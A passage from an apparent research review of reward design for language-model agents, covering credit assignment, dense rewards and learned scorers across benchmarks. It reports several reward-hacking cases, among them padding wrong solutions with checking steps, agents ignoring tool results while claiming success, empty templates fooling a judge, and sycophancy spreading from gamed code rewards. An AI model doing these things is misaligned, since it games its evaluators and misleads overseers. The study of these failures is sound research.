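| Tool call | Gap afterwards | Own credit | Credit with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3.9 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
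| Open the right document | 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.74 |
| Open it again | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Find the passage | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The calls' own credits always add up to the logarithm of the total reduction, here $\ln 8$, however often the agent reopens the document. Look-ahead gives the search the credit it deserves, but it also gives 0.31 to the pointless reopening. Tao and colleagues accept this loss of exact cancellation so that credit can reach earlier calls. They also give calls near the end an extra share of the outcome, then add the result to GRPO's outcome advantage with a weight of 0.2.

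The main results are percentages of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed document collection, and averages over BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web tests.

| Training | 4B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B model, average | 30B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
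| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Outcome rewards alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. TRACE added another 5.6 to 6.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus, whereas GiGPO, which also assigns credit to steps, scored lower than GRPO at both model sizes.

Variations on TRACE with the smaller model are more informative, because they keep the unit of credit fixed and change only the estimate. Rewarding the raw change in log-probability gave 32.4%, against 35.5% for the log ratio. The longest look-ahead gave 28.9%, worse than using no turn-level credit, and weighting that credit too heavily gave 31.1%. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but a spread of almost seven points is hard to dismiss as noise.

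The method depends on a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would carry over directly to a programming agent, whose correct output may be a long patch across several files. For such tasks the estimate would need another source, perhaps running the code.

### Higher success with worse steps

In programming, too, outcome training can improve whole trajectories while making individual steps worse. Zhu and colleagues followed GRPO training on their programming task, DeepCoder-MT, in which an agent can submit up to ten versions of a program. They collected 512 situations from the untrained model's attempts. At each checkpoint, they sampled eight next programs for each situation and measured the share of tests passed. Over training, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331, while the average quality of a single next program fell by 0.097.

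The trained model might rarely reach some of those situations by itself, so the second figure may exaggerate the decline in normal use. But Zhu and colleagues also found no overall improvement in single steps in a separate comparison that drew situations equally from both models.

Finer credit helped where it was accurate. Training with GiGPO improved individual moves in the grid game FrozenLake, but it did not consistently improve individual steps in the programming task, where agents seldom return to exactly the same situation. Zhu and colleagues also used a strong language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge each step, but it did not provide reliable supervision across tasks either.

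However, the steps may have gotten worse because of the reward itself rather than noisy credit. A program that passes on the tenth submission earns the same reward as one that passes on the first. As the agent gets better at repairs, a careless first draft is less likely to end in failure, so the true advantage of a careful draft shrinks, and even perfect credit for this reward would not remove the problem. The exact values used as rewards in FrozenLake included a discount of 5% per move, which penalized delay and may account for part of their benefit.

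Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, changes the task rather than how credit is assigned. It keeps the outcome reward but limits each group of attempts to a random 10% to 100% of the usual number of turns, and tells the agent the limit. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved the programming task at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | A quarter of the turns (%) | All turns (%) |
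|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| GRPO | 29.2 | 59.0 |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 38.1 | 61.2 |

BudgetMix used no step scores, yet step quality stayed level or rose slightly. When retries are scarce, an outcome reward already gives the agent an incentive to get each step right.

### Why flawed actions can survive accurate credit

A common argument for step scores is that outcome rewards reinforce the mistakes in successful trajectories. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, reply that these mistakes should lose out on average. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $q$, and the mistake raises the chance of failure from $p$ to $p+r$. Success then has a probability of $1-p-r$ after the mistake and $1-p-qr$ overall. The difference is $-r(1-q)$, and multiplying by how often the mistake occurs gives an expected advantage of

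$$-q(1-q)\,r$$

This is negative unless the policy always makes the mistake. The derivation assumes that a mistake is no more likely when an attempt is already going well. Liu, Wu and colleagues checked one common mistake, repeating an action, and found it more often in failed attempts. Yet GRPO training made some repetitions more likely.

A study called RAGEN found similar loops in agents trained on outcomes, and Zhang's survey links them to noisy gradients. Liu, Wu and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call *gradient coupling*. In the household game ALFWorld, one prompt often differs from the next by a single new observation, and the agent chooses from a small set of commands. Because the model uses the same weights in every situation, an update that makes a command more likely in one situation also makes it more likely in similar ones. A single training update on one pair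 of situation and action shifted the probabilities of other pairs, most strongly when the action was the same.

They model this by adding a share $\delta$ of the useful action's advantage to that of the flawed one. Suppose the policy takes a useful action half the time, and the action raises the chance of success by 40 points. The average push toward that action is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. In a similar situation, the policy repeats a pointless command 80% of the time, which lowers the chance of success by 10 points and gives a push of −0.016. If 30% of the first push carries over to the pointless command, the net push on that command is +0.014, and it becomes more common. Once the policy takes the useful action 90% of the time, the amount carried over drops to about 0.011, and the pointless command starts to decline.

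The penalty on a mistake is greatest when $q$ is one half and weakens as the mistake becomes more habitual. Liu, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a policy that has already learned from good examples and rarely makes such mistakes. Step scores can help by adding a larger penalty, but they may also strengthen the useful action's push, and they don't address the spillover. A less noisy estimate of the same advantages wouldn't address it either, because the spillover is part of the exact gradient.

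Their remedy for coupling also trains the policy to classify actions as good or bad, so that its internal representations of the two move apart. They added it to GRPO and to two methods with step-level credit, GiGPO and RLVMR, the second of which rewards a prescribed pattern of reasoning. The addition raised average success by 1.9 to 5.8 percentage points in all 12 comparisons, which covered two model sizes and two text-based environments. In ALFWorld, the smaller model succeeded 80.8% of the time with GRPO alone. GiGPO's step-level credit raised this to 87.0%, about as much as the classification training did (86.5%), and combining the two raised it to 90.1%.

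The remedy also gives the agent new information, which weakens the case that coupling caused the original failures. Another language model, DeepSeek V3, helped label good actions, and the full method adds advice from the policy's own critiques to the policy's prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues did find less spillover of updates between good and bad actions, relative to spillover between actions of the same quality, than under GRPO or GiGPO. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to give a policy the same labels and advice without training it to classify actions.

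## Do dense rewards fail even when no scorer is learned?

Developers can also write step rewards by hand, as rules that compare a tool call with a known correct one or check a database after each action. Such a rule has no training data for the policy to drift away from, and it does not change as the policy trains. If agents trained on hand-written rewards fail in the same way as Choudhury's household agent, learned scorers cannot be the only cause.

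### Rewards for look-ups in an airline service agent

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on the airline tasks of Tau-Bench. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up reservations and changes or cancels them within the airline's policy. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the correct one. The benchmark also lists the correct tool calls for each task, so a program can grade every step (which the paper calls a "turn") without a learned scorer.

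The first set of rewards was chosen by intuition. A call that exactly matched a correct one earned 1.0, a partial match 0.5 to 0.99, a look-up 0.3 and any other change to the database 0.1. Each error subtracted 0.1 and each duplicate call 0.2. An agent with 30 billion parameters solved 58% of unseen tasks before training. Training on outcomes alone raised this to 68%, while training with the dense rewards lowered it to 54%.

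The paper's main explanation is that rewards for useful steps turned into penalties. The training method normalises step rewards across the four attempts in a group, separately at each position in the conversation. If three attempts look something up at their second step and the fourth sends a message, which earns nothing, each look-up gets an advantage of +0.5 and the message gets −1.5. If all four look something up, the advantages are zero. Look-ups are routine, which helps explain why their average advantage was only +0.05. The method then adds the outcome's advantage, which is −0.87 for a failed attempt when half the group succeeds, so a look-up in a failed attempt would have a negative total in both examples.

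| Type of call | Reward | Average step advantage | After adding the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Partial match | 0.5 to 0.99 | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Look-up | 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.65 |
| Other database change | 0.1 | +0.03 | −1.45 |
| Error | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Training therefore discouraged look-ups, even though the agent must find the right reservation before cancelling it. Plain GRPO also penalises every look-up in a failed attempt, so the bonus did not create the penalty but was too small to offset it.

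Modecrua and colleagues then recalibrated the rewards. Their procedure is to collect attempts, measure how strongly each type of call correlates with success, and set its reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is weak. The last step is to check that the final advantages have the intended sign, and to repeat the procedure if they don't.

| Type of call | Successful attempts (%) | Failed attempts (%) | Gap | Reward after recalibration |
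|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4 | 1.3 | +67.1 | 1.0, unchanged |
| Partial match | 54.2 | 45.8 | +8.4 | 0.5 or more, unchanged |
| Look-up | 50.1 | 50.0 | +0.1 | 0, down from 0.3 |
| Other database change | 1.0 | 2.6 | −1.6 | −0.1, down from 0.1 |
| Error | 12.0 | 88.0 | −76.0 | −0.1, unchanged |

Look-ups were as common in failures as in successes, so rewarding them did not separate good attempts from bad ones. They may still be necessary, since an agent needs them whether or not it later makes a mistake. The new values don't strictly follow the procedure, because errors and other database changes are both penalized by 0.1 despite very different gaps. The two tables are also hard to reconcile. Outcome advantages average zero within a group, so if look-ups are equally common in successes and failures, the outcome term should raise their advantage about as often as it lowers it.

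A second change discounted later rewards and cut the weight of the separate outcome term to 0.3. On 5,952 recorded attempts, this removed the unintended reversals for both look-ups and partial matches. The agent reached 69.5% with the recalibrated rewards.

### What explains the 14-point gap

Later in the paper, Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap between 68% and 54% to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run. They attribute another 25% to dense rewards spreading the gradient over routine steps, and only 5% to the reversed advantages. By that estimate, the reversals account for about 0.7 of the 14 points. They don't explain how they estimated these shares, and they report no pair of runs that differ only in the learning rate.

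Other results also weaken the case against dense rewards. The outcome-only run lasted 60 updates and the dense run 187, and a smaller agent trained on outcomes declined significantly after update 70. An earlier outcome-only run of the large agent, with plain GRPO and 480 updates, also scored 54%. Without step rewards, the two training methods have the same formula, yet the two outcome-only runs differed by 14 points. Correcting the direction of the advantages while keeping the original rewards brought the dense agent to 56.5%, still below its score before training.

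The fairest comparison in the paper uses the smaller agent, which has 4 billion parameters. With the same learning rate and KL penalty, and after 60 updates each, outcome-only training reached 64.6% and the recalibrated dense rewards reached 62.0%. The test has 50 tasks with four attempts each, so the difference may be due to chance. The smaller agent later reached 68.0%, but that run also had a new prompt, stricter matching of tool calls and 430 updates.

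A better-controlled experiment casts doubt on the idea that training should focus on the decisive steps. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to Tau-Bench. For each of five seeds, they collected one batch of attempts and trained every version of the agent on it. A program measured how much of the required database change each attempt had made. The versions differed in which steps received credit and in whether they used this graded result or a plain pass or fail.

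| Training signal | Partial-credit score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail, shared by all steps | 0.484 |
| Graded result, shared by all steps | 0.563 |
| Graded result, credited to the steps that made progress | 0.510 |
| Graded result, credited to random steps (four seeds) | 0.513 |

In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came from one step, the final change to the database. But success took five to eight tool calls, and the final change used identifiers, such as order and product numbers, that earlier look-ups had returned. Rewarding only measurable progress therefore gave no credit to most of the necessary steps, and it did no better than rewarding random steps. In a second test, a different model scored 4.8 percentage points lower when a single step got all the credit than when all steps shared the same total, but it scored no lower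 when all the tool calls shared it.

The program measured progress exactly, so this failure didn't come from scorer error, and it isn't reward hacking. Zhou and colleagues compare agents after training on a single batch, before the agents start collecting different data, so their results don't show what happens over hundreds of updates.

### Rewards that leave extra calls free

Longer runs show a failure closer to Choudhury's. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained agents on questions that break down into sub-tasks, with code to check the result of each. The agent received one reward per trajectory. If it solved $\hat n$ of $n$ sub-tasks with $c$ tool calls, its *recall* was $\hat n/n$ and its *precision* $\hat n/c$. The standard way to combine the two is the F1 score, which here simplifies to

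$$F_1=\frac{2\hat n}{n+c}$$

For a question with four sub-tasks, the three possible rewards compare as follows:

| Attempt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves one sub-task with one call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Solves all four with four calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves all four with sixteen calls | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

When the reward was recall alone, the number of turns rose sharply until training collapsed. Recall doesn't penalize useless calls, so any call with even a small chance of solving another sub-task raises the expected reward. With precision alone, the agent made very few calls, and training also collapsed, though later. Training stayed stable with F1. All three rewards used the same exact checks, so the collapses came from the behavior each reward encouraged.

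Agents can also learn to ask too few questions, which can be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy (2026) trained agents that question a patient before choosing an action. When the starting model already gathered evidence carefully, training raised the total reward by cutting questions, but performance on high-risk cases got worse.

In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward rule but kept the same judge. Their agent answers questions about images by cropping them or searching for images and text. Each training question came with a list of the evidence needed to answer it. The judge, a language model whose weights stayed fixed, assessed whether each call was aimed at a needed piece of evidence and whether the agent then extracted that evidence from the result.

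| Reward added to the answer reward | Search accuracy (%) | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 3.11 |
| Aiming at needed evidence | 34.6 | 5.36 |
| Aiming at it and extracting it, with a penalty for repeats | 59.4 | 1.55 |

The run that rewarded only the aim of a call had the same warning pattern as Choudhury's. Its process reward climbed to about 1.6 late in training, while its answer reward collapsed after about 100 updates. In one example, the agent had to find a game's Nintendo Switch release date. The first search returned the date, but the agent searched eight more times before giving the right answer. A judge would have been correct to mark every one of those searches as aimed at the release date.

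The final reward formula credits only the first call aimed at each piece of evidence, and a perfect path scores 1 before scaling, so the failed version's process reward of 1.6 suggests that it also rewarded repeats. Adding a reward for extracting the evidence prevented the collapse even without the penalty for repeats, though 13.5% of calls were then redundant, compared with 1.0% with the penalty. Repeating a failed search is penalized by only 0.1, while finding the evidence adds 0.7, so a retry is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in seven. The gain over answer-only training, which used a smaller training set, was mainly in efficiency.

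Reward and performance can diverge in the same way even when the reward is purely rule-based. *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write database queries, with up to four tries per question. After each failed try, a program compared the query with the correct one and reported which parts were wrong. A correct query received 2 points, halved for each extra try. The reward also included the improvement in similarity to the correct query between the first and last tries, or −0.25 if similarity did not improve.

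Without the halving, reward kept rising, but accuracy was 47.5% instead of 64.3% on the standard test BIRD, and 61.3% instead of 87.1% on Spider, another standard test. Both scores were below those of the untrained model. Under the published formula, removing the halving lets the model earn more by writing a poor query first and then a correct one. A correct first query earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 from these two terms. A first query with a similarity of 0.3, followed by an exact match, earns 2 + 0.7 = 2.7 without the halving but only 1.7 with it. The tests allowed one try and gave no feedback, so the model may still have been able to reach correct queries with feedback and more tries. But it had become worse at the task its developers cared about, even though the reward used no learned scorer.

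### Research agents that ignore their tools

Agents can also satisfy a reward without using the information they retrieve, which *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls *tool-call hacking*. Research agents commonly receive one reward for well-formed tool calls and another for the right answer. An agent can earn both by making a valid search, ignoring the results and answering from memory. This can happen without a step scorer or a dense reward.

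Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of retrieval tools. The retrained agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. This is weak evidence of hacking, because web search may be the best source for many questions. In a more direct test, they replaced the text a tool returned with the single word "content". The agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. They call this behaviour typical, but give only one example and don't report how often it occurred.

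Their remedy requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the result was helpful and, if so, to cite the passages it used. Three rewards then apply:

- *Citation:* a step earns +1 if its statement and citations are consistent and refer to real passages, and −1 otherwise.
- *Sensitivity to evidence:* the training software replaces cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the agent's probability of calling the result helpful falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7.
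- *Answer:* early in training, a language model mainly judges whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy rises, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

The resulting agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA and 78.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for the retrained DeepResearcher. Without the reward for supported answers, training often collapsed. The agent had also learned from GPT-5 trajectories before reinforcement learning, so the rewards may not explain the whole gain. After imitation alone, however, it scored only 45.5% and 41.9%.

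The sensitivity reward also has a weakness, because it teaches the agent to respond to what a passage says but not to check it. When the agent calls a result unhelpful, the software inserts a passage written to look relevant, whether or not it is true, and rewards the agent for becoming more confident. The model that judges whether answers are supported is itself learned, so the agent could learn to exploit it during training.

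### Hand-written rewards that help

Rewards for successful tool calls worked well in *SpeechGym* by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), where agents handle customer service by voice. Each successful tool call earned 0.1 and each failed one lost 0.1, with the outcome reward added at the end. Most attempts failed at first, so outcome rewards alone gave a training signal in only 16% of groups of attempts. Adding the tool-call rewards raised this to 99.6%, because four failed attempts that would each have scored zero might now score 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

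On a separate voice test, the agent's success rate rose from 24% before training to 53% after, and it used fewer turns. Because the comparison is with the untrained agent, it doesn't show how much outcome rewards alone would have helped. The agent could also have collected extra reward through unnecessary look-ups, since ten successful ones earn about as much as completing the task, but it did not.

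The airline study's criterion may explain why rewarding look-ups worked better here. The untrained voice agent misheard a name, number or other detail in 32% of attempts, and a call fails if the agent mishears a detail. A successful look-up therefore shows that the agent heard the customer correctly, but it reveals little in a text conversation.

Dense rewards also helped in several other agent experiments. Murphy found that rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty worked better than outcome-only training in all three runs on a diagnostic task. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026), search agents earned a reward each time their answer got closer to the known one. Removing this reward lowered performance by about 15% on average on questions that need several searches, but by only about 4% on simpler ones. *ERA* (2025) added rewards for subgoals and for good behaviour in simulated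 household tasks, and the success rate rose from 46% to 60%.

The effect can depend on the training algorithm as well as the reward. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an agent with the built-in rewards of the text game TextWorld. The agent scored 0.29 before training. With a reward about every three steps, it still scored 0.29 after training with PPO but reached 0.55 with RLOO. With a reward at almost every step, both algorithms did better than with outcome rewards alone.

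### Separating the incentive from the scorer

Exact checks do not prevent failure when the reward leaves out something the developer cares about, such as avoiding extra calls or making a good first attempt. A more accurate scorer would not have helped in ASTRA or in the query-writing task, because the checks there already ran as code. These results suggest that the incentive is partly to blame.

Other failures seem to need a learned scorer. In Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics runs, a program that checked the answer would have rejected the one-sentence solution that earned full marks, and rewording a solution would not have changed the program's result. Drift is also a problem of learned scorers. Hand-written rules can still contain mistakes. In the airline study, a more careful comparison of tool calls removed 23.5% of false matches.

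PURE and the study by Long and colleagues varied the reward rule under a model's scores, and ASTRA varied it under exact checks. They used different tasks and policies, so their results can't separate the two causes. An experiment that could would vary both in the same environment. ASTRA's tasks would suit it, because code can check every sub-task. A learned scorer could be trained to predict the code's verdicts from the starting policy's attempts, which gives four versions:

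| Reward rule | Exact checks | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall only | Tests the incentive alone | Tests both causes together |
| F1 | Serves as the control | Tests the scorer alone |

All four versions would need the same starting policy, learning rate and number of updates, with several runs of each. The code would measure true success throughout, including in the runs that train on the learned scorer. If the incentive is the main cause, both recall versions should collapse and both F1 versions should stay stable. If the scorer is the main cause, the learned score should diverge from true success under either rule. The runs would have to be long, since the decline in Choudhury's household game took hundreds of updates.

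A version of the experiment with step-level credit would also need Zhou and colleagues' control, which assigns the same credits to random steps of the same attempt. Without it, a drop in performance from concentrating credit on too few steps could look like the result of an error in the scorer.

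## Does a better or regularly retrained scorer stop the exploitation?

Many of the scorers that failed in these experiments were small or trained on narrow data, so developers might reasonably hope to repair them. They can train a scorer on examples that fooled it, have it reason in writing before it gives a verdict, or update it as the policy changes.

### Fixed tests and further training

Developers usually check a scorer on a fixed set of examples. A harder test is to train a policy against the scorer and measure true success during training. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that results on the first test may not predict results on the second, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a case in which they did not. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a language model that judged the final answer. One judge was 97.9% accurate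 on a fixed test and another was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three.

A fixed test counts a judge's errors, but training can reinforce only those the policy triggers. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the starting policy produces a type of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per update, a type that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts and the judge accepts 90% of the time would earn a reward about once in 43 updates. A type that makes up 4% of answers would earn about three rewards per update, even if the judge accepted it only 30% of the time. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the type with the highest product. It exploited the type that the judge accepted most often first in only six of them.

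The small policy rarely produced such answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of them. They also simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one type of bad answer. In the two runs where the rule blocked the type the policy had exploited first, exploitation began 10 and 20 updates later, with a different type.

### Training on examples that fool the scorer

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, looked for edits that make a correct mathematics solution wrong but raise its score from a PRM. Because searching only for the largest gain tends to return many versions of one trick, they used MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid had 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit at five strengths. The edits included stating a wrong conclusion confidently,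 padding it with apparent checks and repeating it. For each solution, the search tried one edit of each kind and then 40 variations on the edits it had kept, while a program confirmed that the new answer was wrong.

The search covered 107 solutions to school-level word problems, using a Qwen PRM that scores steps from 0 to 1. When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, 44 edits raised it, by as much as 0.294. When the score was the minimum, only one edit raised it. Most of the successful edits changed the final answer and then added fluent checking steps. In a control experiment, meaningless filler also raised the average, but arithmetic errors without filler never did.

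The padding works for a simple reason. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

Suppose the four steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Changing the last step to a wrong answer lowers that step's score to 0.2 and the average to 0.7. Adding four checking steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.825, so the wrong solution now has a higher average than the correct one. Its lowest step score is still 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the correct solution.

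As with PURE, padding cannot raise the minimum step score, but rewriting the lowest-scoring step can. The minimum also fails if the scorer rates every wrong step highly. On the harder problems of MATH-500, 19 edits raised the minimum and 41 raised the average. The largest gain was 0.020 for the minimum and 0.232 for the average. None of the five kinds of edit shortens a solution, so this search could not have found the one-sentence reply that exploited the lowest-step rule in Tiwari and colleagues' training run.

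Shihab and Afrin then repaired the PRM. They fine-tuned it on successful edits from half of the problems, so that each original solution would outscore its edited version, and added a term to keep scores on ordinary solutions steady. A fresh search on the other half gave these results:

| Measure on 54 unseen problems | Before repair | After repair (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a successful edit | 8 | 2 to 4 |
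| Largest gain in score | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |
| Ranking of correct above corrupted solutions (1 is perfect) | 0.884 | 0.915 to 0.935 |
| Error of the scores as probabilities (lower is better) | 0.342 | 0.365 to 0.385 |

The repair carried over to unseen problems, but the worst edit still achieved between half and two-thirds of the original gain. An earlier, simpler repair seemed to work better, leaving only one successful edit on unseen problems, with a gain of 0.009, but it was not tested with matched searches before and after the repair. All the edits used for the later repair were padding, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of attack. Edits from a random search repaired the scorer at least as well as those from MAP-Elites, which suggests that the fine-tuning mattered more than the variety of the examples.

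Shihab and Afrin also warn against treating the share of failures found and repaired as a guarantee. They built an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew how severe each failure was. Repairing 55% of the cells left the worst failure at 95% of its original severity, and repairing 82% left it unchanged. Even repairing 96% left it at 62%. Repairing more cells limits how many severe failures can remain, but a single unrepaired cell can be as bad as any before the repair.

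A bound on the worst case needs a measure of distance between attacks. If the largest gain left among the tested attacks is $\varepsilon$, every possible attack lies within a distance $r$ of a tested one, and the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then no attack can gain more than

$$\varepsilon+L\,r$$

Nobody knows $L$ or $r$ for solutions written in ordinary language. Shihab and Afrin did not train a policy against the repaired scorer, so it has passed only the first kind of test.

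In another version of this remedy, a second model keeps generating new errors while the scorer trains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to rewrite correct mathematics steps as wrong ones. The generator earns +1 if the scorer accepts a wrong step, 0 if the scorer catches it and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The scorer earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the steps it trains on are correct, and the rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the scorer doesn't forget how to catch earlier errors.

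Juneja and colleagues did use the resulting scorer as a reward. A 12-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO reached 86.8% on MATH-500, compared with 83.0% with the strongest other PRM and 80.0% with outcome rewards. The final accuracy rules out a collapse like those in Tiwari and colleagues' runs, but we would need the curves of score and accuracy to tell whether exploitation had begun. The scorer also missed some errors, such as applying a theorem whose conditions do not hold, perhaps because the generator seldom produced them. Because the generator only learns to write wrong steps, this training doesn't expose the scorer to solutions padded with correct steps.

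Defences may carry over further than the padding experiment could show. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit a frozen reward model that scored whole responses. They also trained an auditor to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. But attacks carried over too, as a policy trained to game code rewards also became more likely to flatter users.

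### Judges that reason before scoring

A scorer that writes out its reasoning can work through a solution before scoring it. The clearest test with agents is in *SWE-World* (2026), where agents fix bugs in real software. Running the software's tests for every attempt takes a lot of computing resources, so one language model imitates the output of the agent's commands and another predicts the test report and passes or fails the attempt. The second model learned to reason from a stronger model's explanations, which led from each code change to its known test result. Reasoning raised the second model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% with the same amount of training data.

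In reinforcement learning, agents trained with a judge that gave no written reasoning made drastically shorter attempts after update 20, because they had learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the judge passed. With the reasoning judge, reward rose steadily and attempts shortened only gently. Success on real tests also rose, from 52.0% to 55.0% for a 32-billion-parameter agent and from 25.6% to 30.0% for a smaller one.

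The judge in the successful run was far from perfect. On a held-out set, about 22% of the attempts it passed were failures. But it scored whole trajectories rather than steps, and there was only one comparison run. The reasoning judge was also more accurate, so the protection may have come from accuracy rather than reasoning.

Written reasoning can also create new weaknesses. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model learned to propose research ideas, and a judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The model began to submit an empty template with a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave the proposal full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data and approached 1 by the eleventh. The researchers found the problem by reading samples with full marks and fixed it by changing the judge.

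Rahman and colleagues' scorer also wrote out its checks, and padding was not the only way to exploit it. Under a reward rule that divided by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step, and a better scorer would not remove the incentive to do so.

A judge trained on process rewards can learn to exploit them too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the researchers rewarded a judge for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, they instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

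### Scorers that change with the policy

Choudhury's retraining rounds and iStar's joint training both update the scorer as the policy changes, but neither study compares an updated scorer with a frozen one in otherwise identical training runs.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen scorer with one that kept learning, using written mathematics. The scorer rated the whole solution against a reference answer. Training collapsed around update 120 with the frozen scorer but did not collapse with the one that kept learning.

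After each batch, their scorer learns from pairs of solutions. In each pair, the better solution is one that the policy wrote and a rule-based checker accepted, and the worse one is the same solution after another language model has changed it to reach a wrong answer. On a separate test, 96% of the solutions that the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions. The checker suits this training because reliable examples matter more here than complete coverage. However, the pairs never include the policy's own exploits as bad examples, so the scorer may not learn directly to reject them.

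The checker also ties the scorer to something outside the training loop. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a scorer that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. The score would then look stable even though neither model was tracking the task.

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics, or written criteria, for agents that answer questions by searching the web. A language model compares the best attempt at a question with the worst and with the second best, then drafts rubrics about how the agent searched. A draft enters a candidate pool only if its scores differ between attempts and correlate with the quality of the answers. When enough drafts have accumulated, the model merges recurring ideas into general rubrics, such as stopping once the evidence is sufficient. ARBOR drops a rubric that repeatedly fails to distinguish between attempts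 or no longer correlates with good answers.

ARBOR uses two rubrics at a time. Under each one, a judge compares attempts in pairs, and an attempt gets 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. ARBOR averages these results, subtracts the group's mean and adds a tenth of the difference to the answer reward. The rubrics cover the search process, but the score applies to the whole trajectory. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four sets of questions for three model sizes.

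| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on answers only | 55.6 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Fixed rubrics written for each question | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| ARBOR's drafts, each used once | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| ARBOR | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |

The rubrics that ARBOR drafts and uses only once are the freshest, because each comes from the attempts it scores. They still did worse than the stored rubrics, so filtering and reuse seem to matter as well as freshness. Waiting too long to merge drafts also hurt results. The same model judged the attempts in training and graded these answers, although a different grader found the same trend. Exact matches with the known answers rose by less, 1.5 to 2.0 points over GRPO.

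Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not report whether agents learned to exploit the rubrics. The retirement rule could catch some exploits, because a rubric that agents satisfy without answering better should lose its correlation with answer quality. But ARBOR calculates that correlation over the rubric's whole life, so a rubric with a long good record would take longer to retire. The risk is greatest when all attempts at a question earn the same answer reward. For the 8-billion-parameter model, only the rubrics made rewards differ in about 17% of groups of attempts, and in those groups the answer rewards can't be used to check whether the judge prefers better searches.

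Another proposal is to discount uncertain scores. Disagreement within Choudhury's ensemble did not reveal the exploitation. Wang and colleagues describe AdvPO, which instead estimates uncertainty from the activations in the scorer's last layer and uses it to flag unreliable scores during training. This might detect unfamiliar outputs on which an ensemble agrees, but no published work appears to have tested it on a step scorer for agents.

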